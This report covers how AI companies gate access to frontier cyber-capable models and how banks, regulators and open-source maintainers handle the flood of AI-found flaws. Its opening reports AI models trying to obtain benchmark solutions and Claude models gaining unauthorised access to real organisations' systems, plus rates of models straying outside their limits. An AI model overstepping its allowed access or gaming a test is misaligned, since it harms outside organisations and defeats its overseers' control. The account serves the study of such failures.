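A carefully vetted customer can still cause harm if the model accesses systems it shouldn't. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models were running with reduced refusals and trying to obtain the solutions to ExploitGym, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. It found a fourth case in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected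 Claude to the internet.

Telling a model where it may go is evidently not enough, so the customer's network has to block connections to everything outside the agreed test, and someone has to check those blocks before the test starts. OpenAI now advises Daybreak customers to do this and to have the system review any action that needs extra permissions. Goller agrees about where responsibility lies: "that enforcement lives in your infrastructure, not in the model." The terms should also cover outside companies that build tests for a member, since such a company built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's cases.

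Training can reduce the problem. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI trained the model partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. According to IBTimes Australia, when OpenAI left out the safety instructions it normally adds for customers, GPT-6 Cyber strayed outside its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At those rates, a team that ran 10,000 tests would see about 7 violations instead of 551. The team would still need the network blocks, because any of those 7 could reach a live system.

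### Monitoring members without exposing their secrets

Providers want records of what customers do because misuse can be invisible in a single conversation. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* describes a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question alone could come from a defender. A stolen login is just as hard to spot from a single request.

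Many business customers had zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider checks each request and then discards it. In June 2026 Anthropic ended this for its Mythos and Fable models and began keeping prompts and responses for 30 days. It has not explained why it needs 30 days in particular.

Those records are unusually sensitive for a security team because they may contain its source code, a list of its flaws and working exploits for them. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take about two weeks to patch on average, so a 30-day record will usually include some that are still open to attack. A thief who broke into the provider's store could collect such lists from many members at once. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that regulated companies also objected because adding Anthropic as another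 holder of their data meant notifying customers and rewriting contracts, and that some had rules about who could read legal or medical material.

Anthropic's answer is to let the customer hold the records. It began rolling out an early version of this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 23 November. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes how it works:

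1. The customer keeps its prompts and responses for 30 days in its own cloud storage and holds the encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, occasionally scans the records for about 15 minutes, looking for signs of sophisticated attacks.
3. If the software finds something suspicious, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversation and decides how to respond.
4. Anthropic also gets an alert, but cannot read the conversation.

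Relying on the customer to handle alerts works well if the threat is a thief who has stolen the customer's login, because the customer also wants to catch the thief. It works badly if the culprit is the customer or the employee who reads the alerts. Anthropic would then have to decide, without seeing the evidence, whether to cut off a paying customer. An attacker who spread the work over accounts at two companies would probably also be harder to detect, because neither company can see the other's records. The customer also has to pay people to deal with the alerts, which a bank can afford more easily than a water company.

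OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, has ended up similar in design to Anthropic's, although Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it in August as an alternative to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that customer content stays either on the customer's own systems or in OpenAI's storage under keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across related conversations and send OpenAI a narrow warning. Customers must set up this system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

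Anthropic's fourth test incident is a good reason to keep records somewhere. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the incident, and a later search covered roughly 481 million. Anthropic was searching its own records. If a customer had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, nobody could have found a similar incident seven months later. A member that holds its own records could keep them for a year and let the provider's software scan only the most recent 30 days.

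A provider also has to promise not to repurpose the data it keeps. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that they would be helping to train a competitor. OpenAI's Fouad Matin later told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company meant to use the data only to prevent abuse. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the first message. Members' contracts should require separate consent for safety monitoring and for training.

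If monitoring reveals a violation, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the customer's access at its sole discretion. Activities forbidden in every tier include extortion, mass destruction of data and anything that causes physical damage. Customers can also be removed for using the programme to serve clients without approval.

### A hospital group applies

Fenwick Health is a fictional group of six regional hospitals. Its eight-person security team wants to check the patient portal's code and investigate suspicious activity. Fenwick also hires Quill, a fictional testing firm with 30 staff, to attack its network once a year. Fenwick starts its application to Anthropic on Monday 7 December 2026.

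Fenwick applies for the Defense Access tier. Its intended applicants include regional hospitals, according to ETV Bharat's Hindi-language report on the programme. Running critical infrastructure does not in itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. Fenwick has no red team of its own, and in such cases Anthropic wants the outside testers to apply for themselves.

To apply, one of Fenwick's account administrators submits its registration details and a description of the team's work. Fenwick must declare that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its API keys every week. Codes from a phone app would meet the current rules, but Fenwick would have to change its logins again eight days later, so it sets up phishing-resistant login and short-lived credentials straight away. If Anthropic meets its two-day target, Fenwick gets an answer on Wednesday. The administrator then gives access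 to the eight people who need it and leaves everyone else on the ordinary model.

Quill applies for Red Team Access on the same day, with its testing accreditation as proof. The target for approval is two weeks, which would be 21 December. Approval covers only work on Quill's own systems, so Quill then has to register its testing service separately, which takes about another week. It can start on Fenwick's network on 28 December at the earliest, and probably later because Red Team reviews are running slow. A hospital that needs a test finished by year-end should have asked its testers in November whether they were approved.

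Fenwick lists in writing the systems that Quill may attack and blocks the testers' connections to everything else. The list leaves out live drug pumps, so Quill tests a spare pump on a bench instead. Anthropic's filters should stop actions that could cause physical harm, but a patient's safety shouldn't depend on a filter. Only Quill's staff may give the model instructions. Fenwick receives a finished report and never sees the model's raw output.

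Fenwick's and Quill's prompts go into separate records, so even if Fenwick later joins Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its own storage will not hold what Quill typed about Fenwick's weak points. Fenwick's contract with Quill therefore has to state who keeps the records of Quill's prompts, for how long, and who gets the alerts. Quill also tests the portal with invented patients, so that no real medical details end up in the prompts.

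Fenwick could also apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for essential services with limited resources, which might include a regional hospital group. Quill would have a harder time, because OpenAI does not allow client work under ordinary Daybreak access. Quill would need to join the partner programme, whose members include large firms such as IBM, Accenture and CrowdStrike.

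**Planning for mistakes.** Before the test, Fenwick checks that the blocked connections really are blocked. It also names one person who can cut off the testers at any hour without first asking a manager.

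## Coordinating banks, payment firms and their regulators

A bank has less freedom to choose when to test its systems than a hospital group has with its patient portal, because wages, card payments and transfers between banks have to go through every working day. If a bank takes a payment system offline for repairs, it also delays payments for customers of other banks.

US banks combine modern tools with software written decades ago, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*, and the makers of some older products have stopped fixing them. Banks also rent computing from the same few cloud companies, so one flaw at a supplier could expose many banks at once.

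Finance also has supervisors who can inspect a bank's systems and fine it. In Britain they can hold individual managers responsible as well. A bank is therefore less likely to ignore advice from its supervisor than an open letter from technology companies.

### The meetings of April 2026

In the week that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about the model. The Bank of Canada met major lenders the next day. Canada's banking regulator also warned bank technology chiefs about Mythos in an email that became public under access-to-information rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*).

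Other countries followed within weeks. South Korea's regulator reviewed the risks with financial firms' security officials, and Australia's regulator held several meetings with banks. India's finance minister met banks and officials on 23 April. The next day, participants at a meeting hosted by Japan's Financial Services Agency agreed to form a working group.

Officials could warn banks but could not give them access to the model. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had named as a partner. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, a Reuters report published by CNA on 20 April, said that four more US banks had access. The chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley confirmed that their banks did, and unnamed sources said the same of Bank of America and Citigroup. Some banks without access asked whether JPMorganChase had received an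 unfair advantage.

In May, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that banks with access to the model had several hundred to thousands of flaws to repair, ranked low to moderate in severity. The model was good at combining minor flaws into a serious one, so banks could no longer leave the minor ones for later. They patched some flaws in days that might previously have waited weeks, and they expected to take systems offline more often. These details come from anonymous sources.

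No bank in Britain, the rest of Europe or Australia had access to Mythos in late April, according to iAfrica. Yet Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that a group convened by the Bank of England concluded on 22 April that the British financial sector was "prepared" for the risk. The large British banks could not yet run the model on their own code, so the group can only have been judging their general defences.

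### Who has access in December

On 21 April, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* reported that European banks were expected to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model within days or weeks. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have the model, to keep competition fair. Five weeks later, British banks were still waiting. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, thought Anthropic was willing to provide access but that the matter was "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

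OpenAI moved faster. In June it offered GPT-5.5 Cyber to nine large British banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, and to banks in the EU, Japan and Canada, according to Retail Banker International. AISI had found that this model and Mythos performed similarly in its tests, though Anthropic considered Mythos more capable. If AISI was right, the British banks' main disadvantage lasted about two months.

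In mid-July, the large British banks still had no date for getting access to Mythos. Harriet Rees, a government adviser, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the few banks in Britain with access were mainly the local operations of US lenders. Anthropic said it had begun giving organisations outside the United States access to Mythos 5.

The Federal Reserve had warned banks about Mythos, but it too was waiting for access and could not test the model on its own systems. Its new chair, Kevin Warsh, told senators on 15 July that he was still asking for access to Mythos and other models. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), which republished a CNBC report.

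By December, banks can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Daybreak instead of waiting for an invitation. The five US banks probably moved into Anthropic's top tier with the other Glasswing members. A British or Australian bank must still pass the joint vetting with the US government to join that tier. There is no public list of accepted banks, so outsiders cannot tell how far the access gap between US and foreign banks has closed.

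### What the standing bodies can do

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is the sector's main channel for exchanging warnings. It can reach many firms quickly and organise a joint response, but it cannot order a bank to fix anything.

FS-ISAC issued advice on AI and software flaws in April and later revised it using lessons from members with frontier models. The *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* lists 12 actions. It advises banks to assume that attackers are already exploiting a new flaw, and to cut repair deadlines to "hours or days – not weeks" depending on the risk. It also advises them to join suppliers' programmes that provide fixes before public release, and to develop and test repairs with other banks and suppliers before anyone publishes the flaw. Because FS-ISAC also recommends waiting before adopting new open-source software, banks have to separate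 urgent fixes from updates that can wait.

Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, or CMORG, brings financial firms together with the authorities. It published guidance on frontier AI on 4 June. Repairs that used to take weeks may now have to take days or even hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* sets out 27 controls under five headings:

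- **Governance and leadership:** A named executive owns the risk, bases decisions on evidence and enters AI-related threats in the firm's risk register. The firm updates its appetite for risk and explicitly supports fast repairs, even if they interrupt a service. It improves its most important risk measures and trains its executives.
- **Operating model:** Security and technology teams work at a speed and scale that match AI-driven attacks. Developers build security checks into their work. The firm aligns repairs, incident response and system changes, and it tests its defences continuously instead of at intervals.
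- **Protection:** The firm keeps a current record of its internet-facing systems, user identities, AI tools, supplier connections and the services that depend on them, with an owner for each. It removes unnecessary services and privileges and corrects unsafe settings. It treats AI as a user with privileged access, limits what each account can reach so that a break-in stays contained, and detects attacks in real time. It keeps improving the design of its systems and removes or isolates unsupported technology.
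- **Rapid response:** Monitoring covers key systems, and trained analysts judge how serious each alert is. They use AI under human oversight, and the firm explores automating the first steps of its response. It sets repair deadlines by risk, agrees emergency procedures in advance and uses other protections when it cannot patch immediately. It reports its exposure and the results of repairs, tracks supplier and open-source software, and uses automation to reduce internal delays. Its AI agents must fail safely, and staff watch them for unexpected behaviour.
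- **Collective work:** The firm identifies its critical suppliers and demands more of them. It contacts suppliers and other firms early, plans for coordinated patching across connected systems, and takes part in trusted information sharing.

Most of these controls are familiar security practices done faster. The hardest is probably the explicit support for repairs that interrupt a service, because customers notice an outage immediately but may never hear about an attack the repair prevented. CMORG lets each firm set its own deadlines, which suits firms of different sizes but makes it hard to tell whether a particular firm is meeting the standard.

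The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey chairs, coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August, he asked governments to support the safe release of frontier models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He warned that many countries had no procedures for managing such releases.

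Bailey also wanted financial firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*. Simultaneous disruption can undermine a bank's emergency plan, which often relies on other firms still working. The bank may plan to send urgent payments through another bank or hire outside specialists to restore its systems. If 20 banks go down on the same morning, the other bank may be down too, and the specialists cannot help everyone. Bailey therefore stressed recovery from "bare metal", which means rebuilding a system on empty machines.

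The FSB cannot enforce any of this against a bank. It can get national authorities to compare plans, and in May Bailey invited Anthropic to brief its members on Mythos, according to TechRadar. The FSB has included AI among its priorities for 2027 and is reviewing its own crisis preparations, but it will not publish the final work programme until early next year, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

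### How findings reach banks without the model

By mid-May, large US banks were passing on what they learned to smaller ones, according to Reuters. Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms that month, which removed one obstacle to sharing. The model was expensive for smaller banks, and one source said they lacked the computing power to use it.

Permission to share solves only part of the problem. Knowing about a flaw in JPMorganChase's in-house code is of little use to a community bank that does not run it. A flaw in a product that both banks use matters to both, but usually only the product's maker can fix it. Until there is a patch, each extra person who knows the details could leak them. A vague warning is safer but may not tell a small bank what to do. An opinion article in American Banker argues that FS-ISAC is the right channel for such findings, but needs more authority and money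 to pass them on fast enough.

The quality of the findings is another obstacle. In September, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published firms' accounts of testing frontier models. The models could produce many findings that were technically possible but hard to confirm or rank. Even after experts rejected many, the real ones put heavy pressure on repair teams. A large bank should pass on confirmed flaws with a temporary way to block them, because forwarding raw results would leave the confirming and ranking to banks with fewer experts.

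US law protects much of this exchange, at least until 11 December. Firms could instead send everything through a supervisor, but a central list of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that the US Treasury's financial crimes unit took some systems offline in late November after an intruder got in.

It is often better to start with shared suppliers, because a supplier has the source code, knows who its customers are and can write one fix for all of them. Giving the supplier the model also avoids relying on one bank to warn its competitors. But suppliers cannot find mistakes in a bank's own programs or settings, and banks still have to install the fix.

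Banks cannot rely solely on a supplier's assurance that it is ready. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, found that one senior manager had not taken reasonable steps after relying on a supplier's assurances, some of which only stated what the supplier intended to do, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026).

Financial regulators have less direct control over technology companies than over banks. In July, Britain designated four US cloud providers as critical to its financial sector, which brought them under the regulators' oversight. Rohit Dhawan, the head of AI at Lloyds and another government adviser, told Seers that Britain could do the same with AI companies.

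### A flaw in payment software used by 40 banks

In this fictional example, Marlow Systems makes Ferry, a program that 40 banks use to send payments to each other. Fifteen run it on their own machines, and a hosting company runs it for the other 25. Only two banks, Dunmore and Eastby, have a restricted model, and both run Ferry themselves.

Ferry checks a digital signature on each payment order to make sure the order is genuine, but it skips this check for orders in an old format, which Marlow kept because some business customers still use it. An attacker who got into a bank's network could therefore send forged payments.

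The table reuses the figures from the Lintel example: 14 days to write a patch, 43 to install it and four before a fast attacker starts work. The other dates are invented.

| Day | What happens | Who knows | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dunmore's model finds the flaw | Dunmore | Dunmore can protect itself |
| 2 | Dunmore confirms the flaw and tells Marlow | Dunmore and Marlow | Marlow starts the repair |
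| 5 | Eastby finds the same flaw and reports it | Both banks and Marlow | Eastby can protect itself |
| 6 | Marlow and FS-ISAC warn the other users to block the old format, without explaining the flaw | All 40 banks and the hosting company know there is a problem | The other banks and the hosting company can block the format |
| 12 | Marlow sends a test version to the 15 banks and the hosting company | All 16 could work out the details | They can test the repair |
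| 16 | Marlow releases the patch | Everyone, including attackers | All 16 can install it |
| 20 | A fast attacker starts looking for unpatched banks | | |
| 59 | A bank that takes the median time finishes patching | | |

If Marlow kept quiet until day 16, the other 38 banks would learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers. A bank that took the median time would then be exposed for 39 days, as with Lintel. With the early warning and the test version, the same bank could finish testing before the release and install the patch by day 19.

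Blocking the old format prevents some customers from sending payments until they switch to the new one. A bank could instead check payment orders in the old format by hand, if there are few enough. Marlow should also wait until most users have restricted the old format before it sends out the test version, because a leak on day 12 would give attackers a four-day head start on the public release.

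The hosting company can protect 25 banks by installing one patch, but a faulty patch could stop payments at all 25. This would cause the simultaneous disruption Bailey warned about, even without an attack. The company should try the patch on a few banks first, even if the rest have to wait another day.

Supervisors can ask every bank whether it uses Ferry and when it will install the patch, though they cannot repair the program themselves. Marlow cannot force its customers to answer. If ten of the banks are abroad, their own supervisors have to ask them, which is easier if the authorities have agreed in advance whom to call.

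If Marlow had had the model, it might have found the flaw itself and started the repair without any bank knowing. Giving the model to Marlow would probably help Ferry's users more than giving it to a third bank, because that bank would search much of the same software as Dunmore and Eastby.

### When voluntary coordination becomes compulsory

A supervisor's request is compulsory in practice if a bank that declines must justify its refusal to someone who can punish the bank. How the supervisor later uses the request matters more than its wording.

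In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the British Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI. They wanted firms to find and repair flaws faster, manage risks from suppliers and prepare to recover from attacks. They said in a footnote that the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations. CMORG's guidance followed in June, and in its September review the FCA also said it was not introducing new rules or expectations.

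In November British regulators went further and proposed joint guidance on cyber risk for banks, insurers, payment systems and some other firms. According to A&O Shearman, the guidance would create no new rules, but regulators intend to use it when they supervise firms and enforce existing rules. A senior manager whose bank suffered an attack might have to explain why the bank had not fixed known flaws. The manager could argue that it was reasonable to depart from the guidance, though few would want to do so after a breach.

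The guidance would not apply to British branches of foreign firms, so some US banks with early access to Mythos may face less pressure under it than British banks that had to wait for access.

Supervisors in the euro area moved faster than those in the US. In May, when US regulators had set no formal expectations, the European Central Bank told banks to speed up technology fixes (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). In July it wrote to the chief executives of the largest banks, setting out explicit expectations (MFSA, *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*). The banks can choose how to meet these expectations, but they can hardly ignore them.

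US pressure has been less direct. After the April meeting, several banks tested Mythos at the officials' urging, though no rule required it. In October the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees investment firms, listed automated AI attacks and outside suppliers among its inspection priorities for 2027, according to Dechert (2026).

Pressure from supervisors helps most in getting banks to install patches, because a bank that delays can endanger others. Pressuring banks to share information about flaws is riskier. If Dunmore expects criticism for every flaw it reports, its lawyers will want to review each warning before it reaches Marlow, and the 38 other banks will learn of the flaw later. Supervisors could set firm deadlines for installing critical patches and promise not to penalise a bank merely for reporting a flaw early.

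Supervisors also need to settle what a bank should do when a fast repair would interrupt payments. British rules already make banks set an impact tolerance, the longest disruption to an important service that they consider acceptable. An emergency patch could push a bank past that limit. Bank managers need to know before the next Ferry whether the supervisor would rather have payments stop for six hours or a known flaw stay open over the weekend.

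## Moving flaws from discovery to repair

Before a bank can install a patch, someone has to confirm the flaw and write the patch. For open-source software this work often falls to volunteers, and in 2026 AI models reported suspected flaws far faster than people could check them. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 suspected flaws that its models had found in open-source projects by 2 November. It knew of 629 that maintainers had patched.

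### The work after a model reports a flaw

| Step | Who does it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | The finder, a security firm it hires, or the maintainer | Expert time, less if the report includes a working test |
| Remove duplicates | The finder, then the maintainer | Searching old reports and recent changes to the code |
| Rate severity | The model, then a security firm, then the maintainer | Knowing how people actually use the software |
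| Inform the maintainer | The finder | Writing a short, clear report and agreeing on a pace |
| Write and test a repair | The maintainer, sometimes starting from a patch the model suggests | Developer time and the risk of breaking something else |
| Publish | The maintainer | A new release and a security notice, which attackers also read |
| Install | Distributors, companies and individual users | Testing and interruptions to service |

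To reproduce a flaw, someone runs the software with an input that triggers it. Anthropic uses six outside security firms for this. Some of the work can be automated. In October, OpenAI used an automated system that found 2,300 suspected flaws in the Linux kernel and reproduced 1,700 of them, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The system also built 948 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at under $1,300 each.

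Judging whether a flaw matters is harder to automate. cURL, a program for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who has worked on it for almost thirty years, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that seven experienced maintainers handled its security reports. Assessing a report usually involved several of them and took anywhere from hours to several days.

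Installation can be slow even when the repair is small. An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in Linux, and the kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October. But many companies get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and both were still working on their own updates on 31 October. By then an outside researcher had seen scans that seemed intended to find vulnerable servers.

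Administrators also have more patches to install. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 100 in an average month of 2025. Administrators can start with the flaws that attackers are known to use, which Hackaday puts at about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026 by mid-November. But waiting for known exploitation before patching is getting riskier. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

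### What Anthropic's ledger records

Alongside the totals, Anthropic keeps a public ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A new entry shows only a date and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the full details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that nobody has changed them since the entry was made, though a match doesn't prove that the finding was correct. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, so that attackers can't use the ledger to choose targets.

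Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been checking the ledger against Anthropic's claims. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported his November counts, and the shares below are calculated from them.

| | Findings | Share of all candidates | Share of unique findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 | 100% | |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% | |
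| Neither duplicate nor withdrawn | 5,276 | 13.9% | 100% |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 | 12.8% | 92.2% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Marked fixed | 217 | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The magazine's percentages are confusing. It describes the 4,866 as almost 13% of the unique findings, but they are almost 13% of all candidates. It also puts the fixed share below 0.5%.

The 5,276 findings are those that Anthropic has not withdrawn or marked as duplicates. The magazine also calls them validated, which is too strong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything.

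The 0.6% figure is a harsh measure of repair, because nobody has told maintainers about most of the candidates. A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched, which is 629 of 5,087, or 12.4%, by the dashboard's count. Anthropic does not explain why it counts 629 patches on the dashboard but marks only 217 findings as fixed in the ledger. It may wait to update the ledger until it can publish the details.

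The difference affects one of Garrity's main criticisms, that repairs have stalled. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger in September, so only 15 more had appeared by November. Over the same period, the dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629. If the dashboard is right, repairs continued at a modest pace and the ledger fell behind.

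Garrity's claim about duplicates is better supported. The ledger listed 2 duplicates in September and 1,654 in November. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many findings it had already reported duplicated its other findings, so it stopped counting them. Some maintainers had therefore probably read about the same bug twice.

Anthropic says 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed are real. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were already known. Anthropic says many others are real but still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

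In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The disclosure period has since ended for the 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent by then. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some were surely duplicates or mistakes, and others may have been fixed without an announcement, but maintainers do appear to be overloaded.

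The ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out repairs Glasswing's partners made to their own products. It also can't show how many people installed a patch, how many hours a maintainer spent on a false report, or whether an attacker would ever have found the flaw.

### How long the backlog would take

By 8 October 2026, Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026). At that pace of about 1,000 reviews a month, the remaining 23,000 or so would take until September 2028 if the models found nothing new.

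By 2 November, there were almost 9,000 more candidates, but fewer than 400 more had been reviewed. The October figures are rounded, so the ratio is imprecise, but the queue was clearly growing. Reviewing the 31,590 candidates still waiting would take more than two and a half years at 1,000 a month, or nearly six years at October's slower pace.

These calculations assume a fixed pace, but Anthropic can change the pace or the order of review. In May its model rated 27% of the candidates high or critical. If the same share applied to the 23,000 waiting in October, about 6,200 would be serious, and reviewers could get through those in about six months. The number of serious candidates waiting is probably lower, because Anthropic already reviews those first. But reviewing in order of severity only works if the model's ratings are accurate enough to sort by.

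### Letting maintainers do the checking

Anthropic's main response was to offer maintainers findings without human review. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans open-source projects and emails the findings to their maintainers. Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It had already sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted them.

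Open-source projects have to apply for Anthropic's free AI security scans, and Anthropic chooses those that matter most to infrastructure and users' security. Maintainers can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as untrusted and how they rate severity. They can also pause the reports or go back to receiving only reviewed ones. Unreviewed findings have no publication deadline, but a 90-day deadline may start if Anthropic later confirms a flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

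Before the launch, professional testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. Anthropic counted 85 as fit to report, 11 as real but duplicates, and one as invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, was pleased with the raw reports. He said an engineer can verify a report right away when it includes a working exploit.

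The service moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. That is reasonable if they volunteer for it and have the staff. Anthropic intends the scanner for teams that already keep up with confirmed serious reports, which rules out a project like the fictional Lintel, with its two unpaid volunteers. Small projects still depend on the slow queue for human review.

### Forty-five reports to cURL

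cURL joined the scanner at the end of October. Early on 5 November it received a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, of which the model rated one medium and 44 low. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes entering the 45 reports into cURL's public tracker over several days to spare his colleagues. The maintainers' verdicts were:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
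|---|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong report had the problem backwards. Its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He also found them far too long. Many described faults that no user had ever run into. Eleven of the bugs still needed fixing on 18 November, when he was considering leaving the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

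The distinction between a bug and a vulnerability greatly affects cost. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) separate the cost of finding a suspected flaw from the costs of validating it, proving its impact, preparing a repair, and getting the maintainer to review and ship it. In their model, the validation cost per confirmed vulnerability is the cost of checking one report divided by the share of reports that turn out to be vulnerabilities.

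Suppose checking a report takes three hours at $100 an hour. If 94% of reports describe real vulnerabilities, confirming each one costs about $319. If 11% do, as at cURL, it costs about $2,700. The time and rate are invented, but the ratio between the two costs doesn't depend on them.

cURL may not be typical. People have examined its code for decades, and the team had recently raised its bar for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. Its 45 reports were also nearly all rated low to begin with, whereas the 97 findings in Anthropic's test were all rated high or critical.

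The same scanner had also led to one of the most valuable reports cURL had received in years. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher used it to report a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called the report and its working demonstration awesome.

### Who decides how serious a flaw is

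cURL rated the September flaw high instead of critical. An attack would need someone to upload a file of about the right size to the attacker's server, on a computer whose memory was arranged in a particular way. Stenberg thought that a crash was much likelier than a successful break-in. Such judgments depend on how people use a program, which a model reading the code may not know.

Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity rating to 88% of 1,868 findings in the ledger. They agreed less often on the findings Claude rated critical, where the firms gave the same rating to 170 of 302 (56%).

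Maintainers are more sceptical than the firms. In September, Garrity found that among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. The firms' agreement with Claude may also be overstated, because it was measured only on findings that Anthropic put in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones. By May, the firms had reviewed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical, and had confirmed that rating for only 62% of them.

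In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to defer to the maintainer in most disputes, with exceptions such as flaws that attackers are already using. This is the sensible default, although an overloaded maintainer has a reason to rate flaws low. The catalogue of known flaws has some protection against this. Stenberg notes that if cURL refuses to list a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

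### Four ways to help maintainers

Money is the most obvious remedy. Anthropic's $4 million in donations would come to $786 for each of the 5,087 reports in the dashboard, which pays for less than eight hours of work at $100 an hour. That might cover checking and repairing a simple flaw, but the foundations that received the money have other uses for it, and other companies and independent researchers are also sending reports.

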